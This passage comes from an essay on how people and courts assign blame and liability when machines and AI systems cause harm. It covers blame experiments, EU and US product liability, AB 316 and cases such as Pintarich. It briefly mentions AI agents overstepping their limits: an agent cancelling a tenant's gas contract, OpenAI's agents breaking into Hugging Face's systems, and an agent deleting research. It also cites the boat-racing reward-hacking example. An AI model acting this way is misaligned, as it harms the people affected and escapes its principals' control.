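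Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people see an algorithm as less able than a human to intend and act, so they hold it less responsible for an error and respond less negatively to the brand. Learning would weaken this effect by making the algorithm seem more like a human. The explanation fits their results, but they set out to explain how people respond to a company. Consumers might also respond more harshly to machine-learning errors because they think the company should not have relied on a system it couldn't fully check.

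*The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction* compares programmed behaviour with behaviour that a robot supposedly produces by itself. In an online experiment, 394 people watched a film about soil and then took a quiz with a humanoid robot called Pepper. The questions were deliberately hard, such as how big grains of sand are. After every two answers, Pepper either praised participants lavishly or insulted them, with lines such as "I am impressed by how bad you are at this." Everyone actually saw recordings, but the researchers told some participants that a programmer had specified the feedback in advance and that Pepper had no choice, and told the others that Pepper created the feedback itself and decided freely what to say.

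Participants held Pepper more responsible for feedback they thought it had created, but responsibility ratings averaged only 1.73 out of 5 across the experiment. They found Pepper less likeable after the insults, and believing that a programmer had written them did not make participants more forgiving. People often make a similar mistake about one another when they attribute behaviour to someone's character and overlook the circumstances.

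This experiment doesn't isolate learning either. Nobody told participants that Pepper had learned anything, and the description that called its feedback self-generated also said that it chose freely. The two heating systems that leave a tenant's bedroom cold would make a better test, since their policies are identical and only one came from training. Researchers could tell half the participants that an engineer wrote the policy and half that the system learned it, then ask everyone how much they blame the system, the engineers and the company.

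The evidence on unpredictability is more about perceived minds than about blame. Dawtry and Callan cite Waytz and colleagues (2010) for the idea that people attribute minds to other agents partly because they want to explain and predict what those agents do. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Eyssel and colleagues, in which people credited a robot with more agency when it behaved unpredictably. If people blame machines more when they seem to have more agency, unpredictable machines should attract more blame, but neither finding shows that they do.

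People can understand how a machine works and still be unable to predict what it will do, as with a roulette wheel. Learning more about a machine's mechanism doesn't necessarily make people less willing to blame it. According to Stuart and Kneer, the psychologists Shank and DeSanti described to people several harms that AI systems had caused, and sometimes included information about the algorithm. With that information, people attributed more of a mind to the systems and blamed them more. This goes against the idea that people blame machines because they can't see the mechanism, although a description of a clever algorithm may impress readers without helping them predict what the system will do.

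Of the three properties that people include in "complexity", the number of outputs has the least evidence behind it. None of these experiments gave a machine more outputs while leaving its instructions and other abilities unchanged. Opacity has only slightly more evidence, and the results are mixed. Discretion has far more support than either.

### The same act by a person and by a machine

Another group of experiments keeps the act the same and changes who or what performs it. Bertram Malle and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. According to Stuart and Kneer, people thought it less wrong for a robot than for a human to divert the trolley, and they blamed a robot more than a human for letting the larger number die. A later version compared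 a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and an AI without a body. People blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the human for not saving the larger number, and blamed the other two machines more.

People expect a machine to save the larger number and blame it when it doesn't, so they don't seem simply lenient or harsh towards machines. In several of these experiments, roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming a machine.

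In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer used their story about Shill & Co.'s potato fields to compare three kinds of agent. Jarvis was an employee for some of the 513 American participants, a subcontracting company for others, and a robot for the rest. Participants thought the act equally wrong in all three cases but blamed the robot somewhat less. Their judgments depended far more on whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser caused pollution than on which kind of agent Jarvis was.

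Stuart and Kneer also asked participants whether the robot knew about the pollution or only "knew" about it, in scare quotes. Participants were mostly unwilling to switch to the scare quotes, which suggests that they meant the robot's knowledge literally, though some may have overlooked the quotation marks in an online survey.

Strangely, people blamed the robot less when villagers fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once somebody has been hurt, people hesitate to blame a machine because doing so might let the humans responsible escape blame. They did not find the effect again when they compared the three versions of the robot, so it needs more evidence before anyone relies on it.

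In the largest of these studies, *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (2024), Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues asked 2,647 people from several countries to act as investigators of a crash at a busy intersection. Either a taxi driver or a self-driving car had hit another car and injured the person in it, and the initial account deliberately left the cause unclear. After reading that account, participants gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8.

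Participants then received five pieces of evidence, about whether the driver or car had meant to crash, had wanted to, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. Average blame rose to 73, and the difference between car and driver disappeared. People apparently judged the machine a little more harshly when they had to guess, but not when they had the facts. In all 14 of the combinations of evidence that drew the most blame, the driver or car made no effort to avoid the crash. For a car, evidence of effort could be as simple as brake lights.

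The same evidence didn't always affect blame for the driver and the car equally. Learning that the crash was intentional added about 12 points to the blame for the taxi driver but only 6 for the car. Participants may have found it hard to imagine a car crashing on purpose.

Other studies disagree about whether people blame self-driving cars more or less than human drivers. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people blamed the cars less for injuring pedestrians, and a 2020 study in which people blamed the cars more. In a 2021 study with six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more in five. In the sixth, the vehicle passed a stopped bus and hit people crossing in front of the bus. The researchers suggested that only a human driver could have understood that a stopped bus means pedestrians may be nearby. If so, people blamed the human more for failing to act on a warning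 they didn't expect the car to recognize.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. In each story, a person and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. People blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that followed it, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a machine.

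Carro and Lagnado's role swap doesn't fit this pattern, because people gave 94 points to a human who chose to hack banks and 74 to an AI that made the same choice. Their AI is less independent than Meier and colleagues' machines, which act autonomously alongside a person. It works for a user who asked it for money, so participants may have put some of the fault on whoever built it or left it to run.

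### Does blaming the machine let people off?

In its first round of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave doses to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the mistake on a "very complex" algorithm. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes this case and tests whether such an excuse could work.

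In Joo's first study, 180 people read about real incidents of this kind and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point that participants gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind it had, the AI's share was about 4 percentage points higher and the company's about 3 lower.

In a second study, with 163 people, Joo tried to make the AI that allocated vaccines seem more human by telling some participants that it was "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. These participants blamed the AI more than the others did, but they did not blame the company, the programmer or the government less. This time, participants had rated each party's blame on a separate scale instead of dividing 100% of it among them. When Joo went back to dividing 100% in a third study, with 101 people, making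 the AI seem human raised its share of the blame and lowered the company's. Both differences were barely significant, even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

Simple arithmetic could explain the contrast between shares and separate scales. Suppose a participant gives the AI 2 points and the company 6, so their shares are 25% and 75%. If the AI then seems more human and gets 3 points, the shares become 33% and 67%. The company's share has fallen even though the participant blames it as much as before.

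Separate scales therefore give better evidence about whether people excuse one another. Most experiments that used them and changed only the machine found that the change did little or nothing to reduce blame for the humans. In Dawtry and Callan's short accounts of accidents, calling the machine an autonomous robot did not significantly change how much people blamed the manager in charge of safety. In the military story, people rated the commanding officer's blame at about 5.0 out of 7 whichever robot fired the gun, and the operator's at 4.9 or 4.7, depending on the robot. In both experiments, people blamed the humans much more than the robots.

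Kneer and Stuart found a hint of an effect. With the more sophisticated robots, people thought Shill & Co. was less reckless and less wrong to put Jarvis in charge of the fields. They also blamed the company slightly less, but a gap this large would turn up by chance about 5.5% of the time if sophistication made no difference, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Even if the effect is real, people may not have moved blame from the company to the robot. They may have blamed the company less because choosing a robot with some understanding of human health is a better decision than choosing one with no concept of it.

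Blame for people falls much more when their own part in the story changes. In Furlough's accident scenarios, someone who only monitored the robot had less to do with the harm than someone who operated it. In Carro and Lagnado's study, blame for the user was 37 points lower when the user asked for money than when the user ordered a crime. These differences explain why the person deserves less blame, even if the machine deserves none.

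In Meier and colleagues' third study, more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other. The pattern was the same for humans and machines, so it looks like a general habit of comparing culprits.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado told the story of the hacked banks again but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, people who read this version gave the user 28 points of blame, compared with 50 from those who had read about a single AI system, though the user did the same thing in both. The language model got 70 points and the tool 79, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Simply having more culprits in the story seems to have reduced the blame people gave the user.

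Adding the AI's developer similarly lowered ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. In one version, the developer's tests had revealed that the system could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, the developer had never run the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both. They don't seem to have thought ignorance was much of an excuse when the company could have tested the system.

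Automation can increase the blame placed on companies and programmers. Stojilović and colleagues found that people gave a taxi company 68 points of blame when its self-driving car crashed and 35 when its human driver did. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 71 points and its manufacturer 66, but gave the human driver's instructor 21. The injured person also got slightly more blame when the car was self-driving (26 points compared with 21), perhaps because participants assumed that the car drove better than a human and looked for a mistake elsewhere. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi also found that faulty algorithms harmed a brand more when they were of a kind that seemed more human.

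The Stanford excuse therefore looks weaker than the hospital's leaders might have hoped. Making a machine seem more like an agent leads people to blame it more, but by itself does little to reduce their blame of whoever built or deployed it. A user is better placed to avoid blame, because a story about an AI system usually also includes a developer and several components that draw some of the attention.

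People may be readier to blame a machine when doing so excuses them rather than someone else. *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people worked with a robot. When the robot was highly autonomous, they blamed it for errors more than they blamed themselves or other participants, but they didn't give it more of the credit for successes. Most participants in the other experiments were judging strangers and had nothing to gain by blaming the machine.

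### Stories, wording and dates

Participants in vignette studies are told things that people would rarely know about a real accident. Stojilović and colleagues could tell participants that a car had tried to avoid the crash, which might take investigators months to establish after a real one. Participants also don't have to act on their ratings. Someone who gives a robot 5 points out of 7 for blame wouldn't necessarily sue its owner, boycott the company or refuse to work beside the robot.

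The wording of the stories is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know when people say a machine decided. *Guilty Artificial Minds* describes its robot as one "which can make its own decisions". Researchers told half of Pepper's quiz-takers that the robot decided freely what to say, and Joo's video app for children had an AI that "can make intentional decisions". People who then treat the machine as a decision-maker may only be accepting what they were told. Kneer and Stuart acknowledge that earlier experiments, including their own, described machines in ways that suggest something close to human agency. They therefore described Jarvis's abilities in more detail, but even the simplest Jarvis "manages" fields and is "aware" of a risk.

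Carro and Lagnado reduced the problem a little by asking people to explain their ratings in their own words. In their first study, 50 people read the version in which the AI chooses to hack banks. About a quarter of the explanations referred to what the AI or the user intended or could foresee, 20% to autonomy, and 18% to the breaking of a norm. Only 6% mentioned what either of them was capable of. The problem partly remained because these people had just read that the AI came up with the hacking by itself. Researchers could run a more direct test by showing people films of a thermostat, an airbag and a car at work, without commentary, then asking them to describe what happened and counting how many wrote "decided".

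Some of the findings may also be out of date. Joo collected data in January and February 2022, and Kneer and Stuart published both of their experiments in 2021, before ChatGPT made talking to a machine common. Most participants then had to imagine a robot that could talk and guess what people were thinking. People who now use such systems at work might find Jarvis more believable, and blame it more. Or they might have seen these systems make enough fluent mistakes to doubt that a machine that talks about pollution understands it. The experiment would be easy to repeat, since it needs only a few hundred people and a page of text.

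## Product liability: defects, learned behaviour and the autonomy defence

A robot owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so a person injured by one has to claim against the people or companies behind it. One way is to prove negligence, by showing that somebody's lack of reasonable care caused a foreseeable harm. Another is product liability, under which a manufacturer must compensate people hurt by a defective product. A product liability claim depends mainly on what was wrong with the product, and much less on how carefully anyone behaved.

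### Why liability can be strict

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California ruled on the case of a waitress who cut her hand when a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in it. One of the judges, Roger Traynor, argued that the bottler should pay even if nobody could show that it had been careless. Unlike a waitress, a bottler can anticipate such hazards and guard against them. It can also insure itself and spread the cost among its customers, whereas the same cost might ruin one injured person. In 1963 the court adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a home workshop tool that had thrown a piece of wood at its user's head. Most American states later adopted it too.

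Traynor's argument about insurance applies to a controller as well as it does to a bottle. His argument about anticipating hazards is weaker if the controller learns behaviour its maker didn't expect, although the maker is still better placed than the customer to test it.

### What counts as a defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a hidden crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect is a danger in the design, so every unit has it. The early airbags that killed small children while working as intended may have had a design defect. A warning defect is a failure to give users information or instructions that would have made the product reasonably safe. The airbags might also have had a warning defect if nobody told parents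 to keep small children out of the front seat.

Every design carries some risk, so courts need a way to decide which designs are defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary users would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court compares the danger with the cost of reducing it, usually by asking whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design.

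California allows injured people to use either test. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a collision, the state's Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. In other cases, jurors must weigh risks and benefits, normally with the help of experts.

### A threshold and a weight

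Suppose two companies sell the heating systems that leave a frail tenant's bedroom cold. One system runs a hand-coded policy, and the other runs an identical policy learned in training with only a thermometer in the hall. If the tenants fall ill, a negligence claim might succeed against the first company and fail against the second, because only the first company's engineer knew about the cold bedroom. The consumer-expectation test gives the same result for both companies, because anyone can see that a heating system shouldn't leave the bedroom cold, and users have no expectations about where its rules came from.

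The risk-utility test gives the same result, though for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bedroom thermometer would cost the second company €15 per system, or €1.5 million for all 100,000 systems. If the thermometers prevented 20 illnesses that cost €200,000 each, they would save €4 million, so leaving them out was unreasonable. The first company had an even cheaper alternative, which was to delete the line that keeps the bedroom valve shut.

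Whether a controller was trained matters more when the claimant can't point to a missing part. If an airbag controller fires at 16 mph for a belted occupant, an expert can criticise that threshold by working out who would have been hurt if it were 14 mph. Changing a weight in a trained network from 0.3172 to 0.31 might alter thousands of outputs slightly or none at all, and hardly anyone could say in advance whether the change would make the product safer. The claimant therefore has to propose a different reward, more varied training data, better testing or a hand-written limit on what the network can do.

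The consumer-expectation test is also of little use when the behaviour involves a trade-off. Most people expect an automated car to stop at a red light, but they have no settled expectation about how it should weigh a 1% risk to a pedestrian against a 0.6% risk to its passenger. This is true whether an engineer set the weight or the system learned it in training.

### What is the design of a trained network?

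To apply the American categories to a trained network, a court must decide what counts as the network's design. At least three answers are possible, and they lead to different results.

The design could be the training recipe, meaning the network's structure, its data and its reward. If engineers run the same recipe twice from different random starting points, they may get one network that keeps the bedroom warm and another that doesn't. The engineers followed the recipe both times, so neither network has a manufacturing defect. The tenant would have to argue that the recipe was too dangerous because it could produce a network that doesn't keep the bedroom warm.

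If the design is the finished set of weights, every copy matches it unless the file is corrupt, so manufacturing defects almost disappear. But the tenant can point to the first network as an alternative design, because it would have cost no more to sell.

If the design is the specification, such as a requirement that every bedroom stay above 18°C, a cold bedroom departs from the design and counts as a manufacturing defect. The company would have to pay without any weighing of costs. This reading is the best one for the tenant, but it would make almost every mistake by a trained network a manufacturing defect. Companies could also avoid liability by writing vaguer specifications.

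The weights seem the best candidate for the product's design, because the company tests and sells them. Training is also more like searching for a design than like manufacturing, since manufacturing software only means copying it.

### Software as a product in Europe

European law mostly avoids this problem because it has a single definition of a defect. The European Union has had strict product liability since 1985, and the European Parliament and Council rewrote the rules in Directive 2024/2853, *on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, not what a particular victim expected, though they must take into account the needs of the product's intended users.

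Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product. Under the new directive it is, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such code into a product is liable for its defects. A digital service can also count as a component. One of the directive's examples is a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, so a company couldn't escape liability by moving a thermostat's policy from the device to a server.

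A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A safer product on the market isn't enough to prove a defect either, so the tenant couldn't win just by pointing to the better network. But if one unit proves defective, a court may treat others from the same production series as defective without examining them. This rule suits software well, since a hundred thousand thermostats may contain exactly the same weights.

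Only human beings can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to their psychological health, damage to property, and the destruction of data that they don't use for work. Property damage is excluded if the property is the defective product itself or something they use only for work. National law determines whether they can also claim for pain and suffering. Financial loss alone, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't give rise to a claim.

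These limits exclude some of the harms that people worry about most with language-model agents. If an agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's research, she cannot claim compensation under the directive, because she used the data professionally. Neither can a nurse if her care home's software unfairly refuses her leave. Both might have claims under other laws, such as contract or employment law.

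### Products that go on learning

When assessing a product's safety, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The European Parliament and Council explain why in recital 32 of the directive. People can legitimately expect a product's software to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

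Recitals help courts interpret a directive but don't create rules. The binding article only lists learning among the circumstances to consider, so an injured person still has to establish a defect. If a learning thermostat unexpectedly starts heating the kitchen at four in the morning and the tenant trips on her way to turn it off, the surprise doesn't by itself make the thermostat defective.

The rule about timing is stricter. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Suppose a thermostat learns from a tenant who keeps turning the heat down to save money, and one winter it lets her flat fall to 9°C. Its maker could once have argued that it was safe when it left the factory. Under the new directive, the maker cannot use that argument for software within its control, and it keeps control for as long as it can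 send updates.

Under recital 40, learning can legally turn a product into a new one if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, that means a change in the product's performance, purpose or type that the maker's risk assessment did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the thermostat went on sale in January 2027 and learned the dangerous routine in January 2035, the period would run until 2045 instead of 2037.

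It may be hard to say when such a change happened, because a learning system can change in thousands of small steps, none of which is substantial alone. Oddly, the definition also lets a maker keep the shorter period if its risk assessment foresaw the change, but applies the longer one if the maker never thought of it. The advantage of having foreseen the change is smaller than it seems, because the risk assessment would be good evidence that the maker sold a thermostat it knew might become dangerous.

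### Proving a defect that nobody can find

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. For a learned policy with billions of parameters, proving this could be hopeless, so the directive makes it easier in several ways. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, much like the one that injured the waitress in 1944.

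Another presumption is for technically complex cases. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the damage. Suppose a national court normally requires about 90% certainty and the evidence makes a defect 60% likely. The claimant would ordinarily lose, but with the presumption she wins unless the manufacturer rebuts it. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make her case hard to prove.

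Opacity therefore helps the injured person in these cases. The European Parliament and Council justify this on the grounds that manufacturers know more about their products than victims do. An innovative medical device can trigger the presumption as well as a neural network, and the court does not conclude in either case that the product decided anything.

Opacity could also help the manufacturer through the development-risk defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. A thermometer left in the bedroom for one night would have exposed the heating system's defect, even if nobody could have found it by inspecting the weights.

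A harder case is behaviour that appears only in a rare combination of circumstances and that no known method of testing or inspection would have revealed. The defence seems to apply, but recital 32 suggests that the maker should remain liable. A court could resolve this conflict by treating the product's ability to develop dangerous behaviour as the defect. The defence would then rarely protect makers of systems that keep learning, because they built in that ability and so knew about it. If the defect is instead the specific behaviour, the defence would be most useful to the makers of the least predictable products, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's aim of protecting injured people.

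Countries may also opt out of the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, some with exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law leaves it out, as Finnish law has long done. The same unforeseeable failure could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

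### Which countries will be late

All 27 member states must put the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August. Another twelve states had draft laws. Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps but published no draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

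Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria will almost certainly be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found on 4 December that the Austrian parliament's website still showed no government bill, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Some of the other countries may have caught up since August. A directive doesn't normally give one private party a claim against another until national law implements it, so a tenant in a late country might have to rely on the older rules.

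### California bars the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). The ban applies to civil claims in general, including negligence.

Few defendants had tried the autonomy defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions only one attempt, by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

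TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that AB 316 could create strict liability for any harm involving AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) says the bill only removes a theoretical defence and doesn't change the basis of liability. But it also quotes another committee's view that defendants might argue that an AI acted unforeseeably, and that the bill was meant to block this argument. If so, TechNet was partly right, because a company is normally negligent only if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and without evidence about foreseeability it would lose much of its defence.

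The final text largely resolves this in the defendants' favour. Amendments in September 2025, which the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) describes as clarifying, preserved defendants' right to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI would do, though not that the AI acted by itself.

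When a learned policy causes harm, a defendant could use the same facts to argue that the system is a separate culprit, which is barred, or that people could not have known beforehand what it would do, which is permitted. Suppose a landlord's AI agent, told to cut the heating bill, cancels the gas contract in January and a tenant falls ill. The landlord can't argue that his responsibility ended because the agent chose to do this. He can argue that a careful landlord would not have expected it from an agent that had managed other buildings for years without trouble.

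The landlord can also blame the agent's developer, and the developer can blame the landlord for giving the agent access to the contract. AB 316 prevents both from blaming the agent but doesn't settle how to divide the fault between them. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

### A driver, a carmaker and 33%

A jury can divide fault between a person and a company without making any finding about the machine, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system helping to steer. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

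Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and so was overriding the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited for, did too little to keep them attentive and exaggerated what the system could do. Before the trial, the judge dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the claims about design and warnings proceed.

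In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jurors had to compare a distracted driver with a company that had sold him a system which made distraction easier. The rules on dividing fault mattered far more than whether Autopilot "decided" not to stop, which would have added nothing to that comparison. Under the new European directive, the fault of a third party such as McGee doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victims. A court applying it might well have put their losses much lower, but if the car was defective, Tesla would have owed them the full amount and could have tried to recover part of it from McGee.

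### Is a chatbot a product?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of the app's chatbots. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product and that its chatbots' output was protected speech, issues that don't arise with a car.

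In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

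The judge's distinction is easiest to apply to features that engineers added by hand, such as an age check, and much harder to apply to what a language model has learned. If training made a chatbot likely to encourage a child's despair, that tendency is a property of the network, but it appears only in the words of the conversations. Directive 2024/2853 draws a similar boundary by treating software, but not information, as a product. Courts in both jurisdictions may have to decide whether a harmful reply is bad information or the malfunction of a product that generates text.

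### Proposals for new liability rules

Politicians disagree about whether existing law is enough. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law on 22 October 2026. The European Commission had proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault had caused an AI system's output. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and nobody calls the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

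Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December AI software will come under the same liability rules as a phone charger. But those rules leave gaps that she could point to. She wants a new law to cover testing and development, whereas the directive applies only to products that have been put on the market or into service. Only human beings can claim compensation under it, so Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026, would get nothing. Kokalari's reply doesn't address these gaps, since the AI Act sets safety requirements and penalties but doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation.

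Two US Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability for AI systems. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish enough about how the systems work. Neither bill makes liability depend on whether the system decided to do what it did.

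### Foreseeable in how much detail?

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that strict liability also applies to the owners of dangerous animals. It has never depended on the harmful thing being passive. A tiger pursues its own goals in many ways, so it meets most philosophers' tests for agency better than any motion planner does, but its owner is still liable for the injuries it causes.

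Whether a machine made a decision could still matter to foreseeability. American courts often ask whether the maker could have foreseen the risk, even in design-defect claims that they call strict. The answer depends on how precisely one describes the harm. The committee recounts how Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program was supposed to win races, but it was rewarded for points and learned to score more by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire.

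Anyone who rewards a program for points rather than for winning can foresee that it may find a way to score without winning, even though nobody predicted that the boat would catch fire. If courts describe risks this generally, few harms from learned policies will be unforeseeable, but if they require the maker to have foreseen the specific event, makers will rarely be liable for unexpected behaviour.

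The general level is the better choice for a system with a lot of discretion. A company that sells an agent to carry out loosely worded goals knows that customers will leave the means to the agent, and can foresee that the agent will sometimes choose harmful means. The more discretion the agent has, the more its maker has to guard against. The autonomy defence would instead treat that discretion as an excuse.

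A defect can be harder to prove when the machine had no harmless option. Suppose an automated car swerves to avoid a child and breaks a cyclist's leg. The car did what its maker intended, and people have no ordinary expectation of what a car should do in that situation. A court would probably ask which options were open, what the sensors had detected and how much time there was. It would assess a human driver the same way, so it would be judging the car's selection of an output almost as if it were a person's decision. But if the court found the selection unreasonable, it would treat it as a product defect and the manufacturer would pay.

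## Where courts and statutes ask whether a machine decided

A court can hold a carmaker liable for a defective car without settling whether the car decided to swerve. In some other areas of law, the result depends on whether a decision was made, or on whose mind was behind a machine's output. For example, an Australian taxpayer lost a dispute over roughly A$300,000 in interest because nobody had thought about the letter that waived it.

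### The tax office's letter

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to both men about a payment arrangement. He then typed some details into a template, and a computer produced and sent a letter. The letter stated that the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including an estimated interest charge. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time.

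Celantano had not read the letter and, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He thought he had only given Pintarich more time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest, and he wrongly believed that he had no power to waive so much. The office later called the letter an error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the 2016 decision came too late because the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter.

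All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like an expression of a conclusion, but there had been no mental process of reaching one, so there was no decision and Pintarich lost.

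The majority took this test from a refugee tribunal case in which the tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the dispute was about when his ruling became final. Justice Kerr, who dissented, accepted that the test describes how people usually make decisions but not that every decision must meet it. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. On that approach, if an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without checking, the letter is still a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not be one, and people could safely ignore it.

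Kerr also noted that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, with people involved only if somebody asked for a review. He concluded that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". The majority answered the charge of unfairness by saying such cases would not arise often. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts this, given how fast agencies were automating their work.

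The dissent is more convincing about fairness, because the office could have checked the letter and Pintarich had no reason to suspect a mistake. Kerr's point was that the office should be bound by what its officer sent out. He didn't claim that the software had decided anything, and the template program hadn't considered the case for a waiver.

If a public landlord's thermostats hold every flat at 19°C, then under the majority's test there is a decision only if an official considered the matter and settled on 19, and the thermostats' switching on and off doesn't count. A language-model agent is a harder case. Suppose the tax office gives an agent the accountant's request and the statutory conditions, and the agent writes a reasoned letter waiving the interest. The agent has done far more of what a decision normally involves than anyone did for Pintarich. But the letter would fail the majority's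 test, because no official with power to waive the interest would have gone through a mental process. Under Kerr's test the letter would probably be a decision, as long as the office had put the agent in charge of such requests.

The majority's rule therefore has the odd consequence that an office decides less as it hands more of its reasoning to a machine. This can help people as well as hurt them. A refusal that no official had considered wouldn't be a decision either, so the office would still have to deal with the request.

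### What Australia did next

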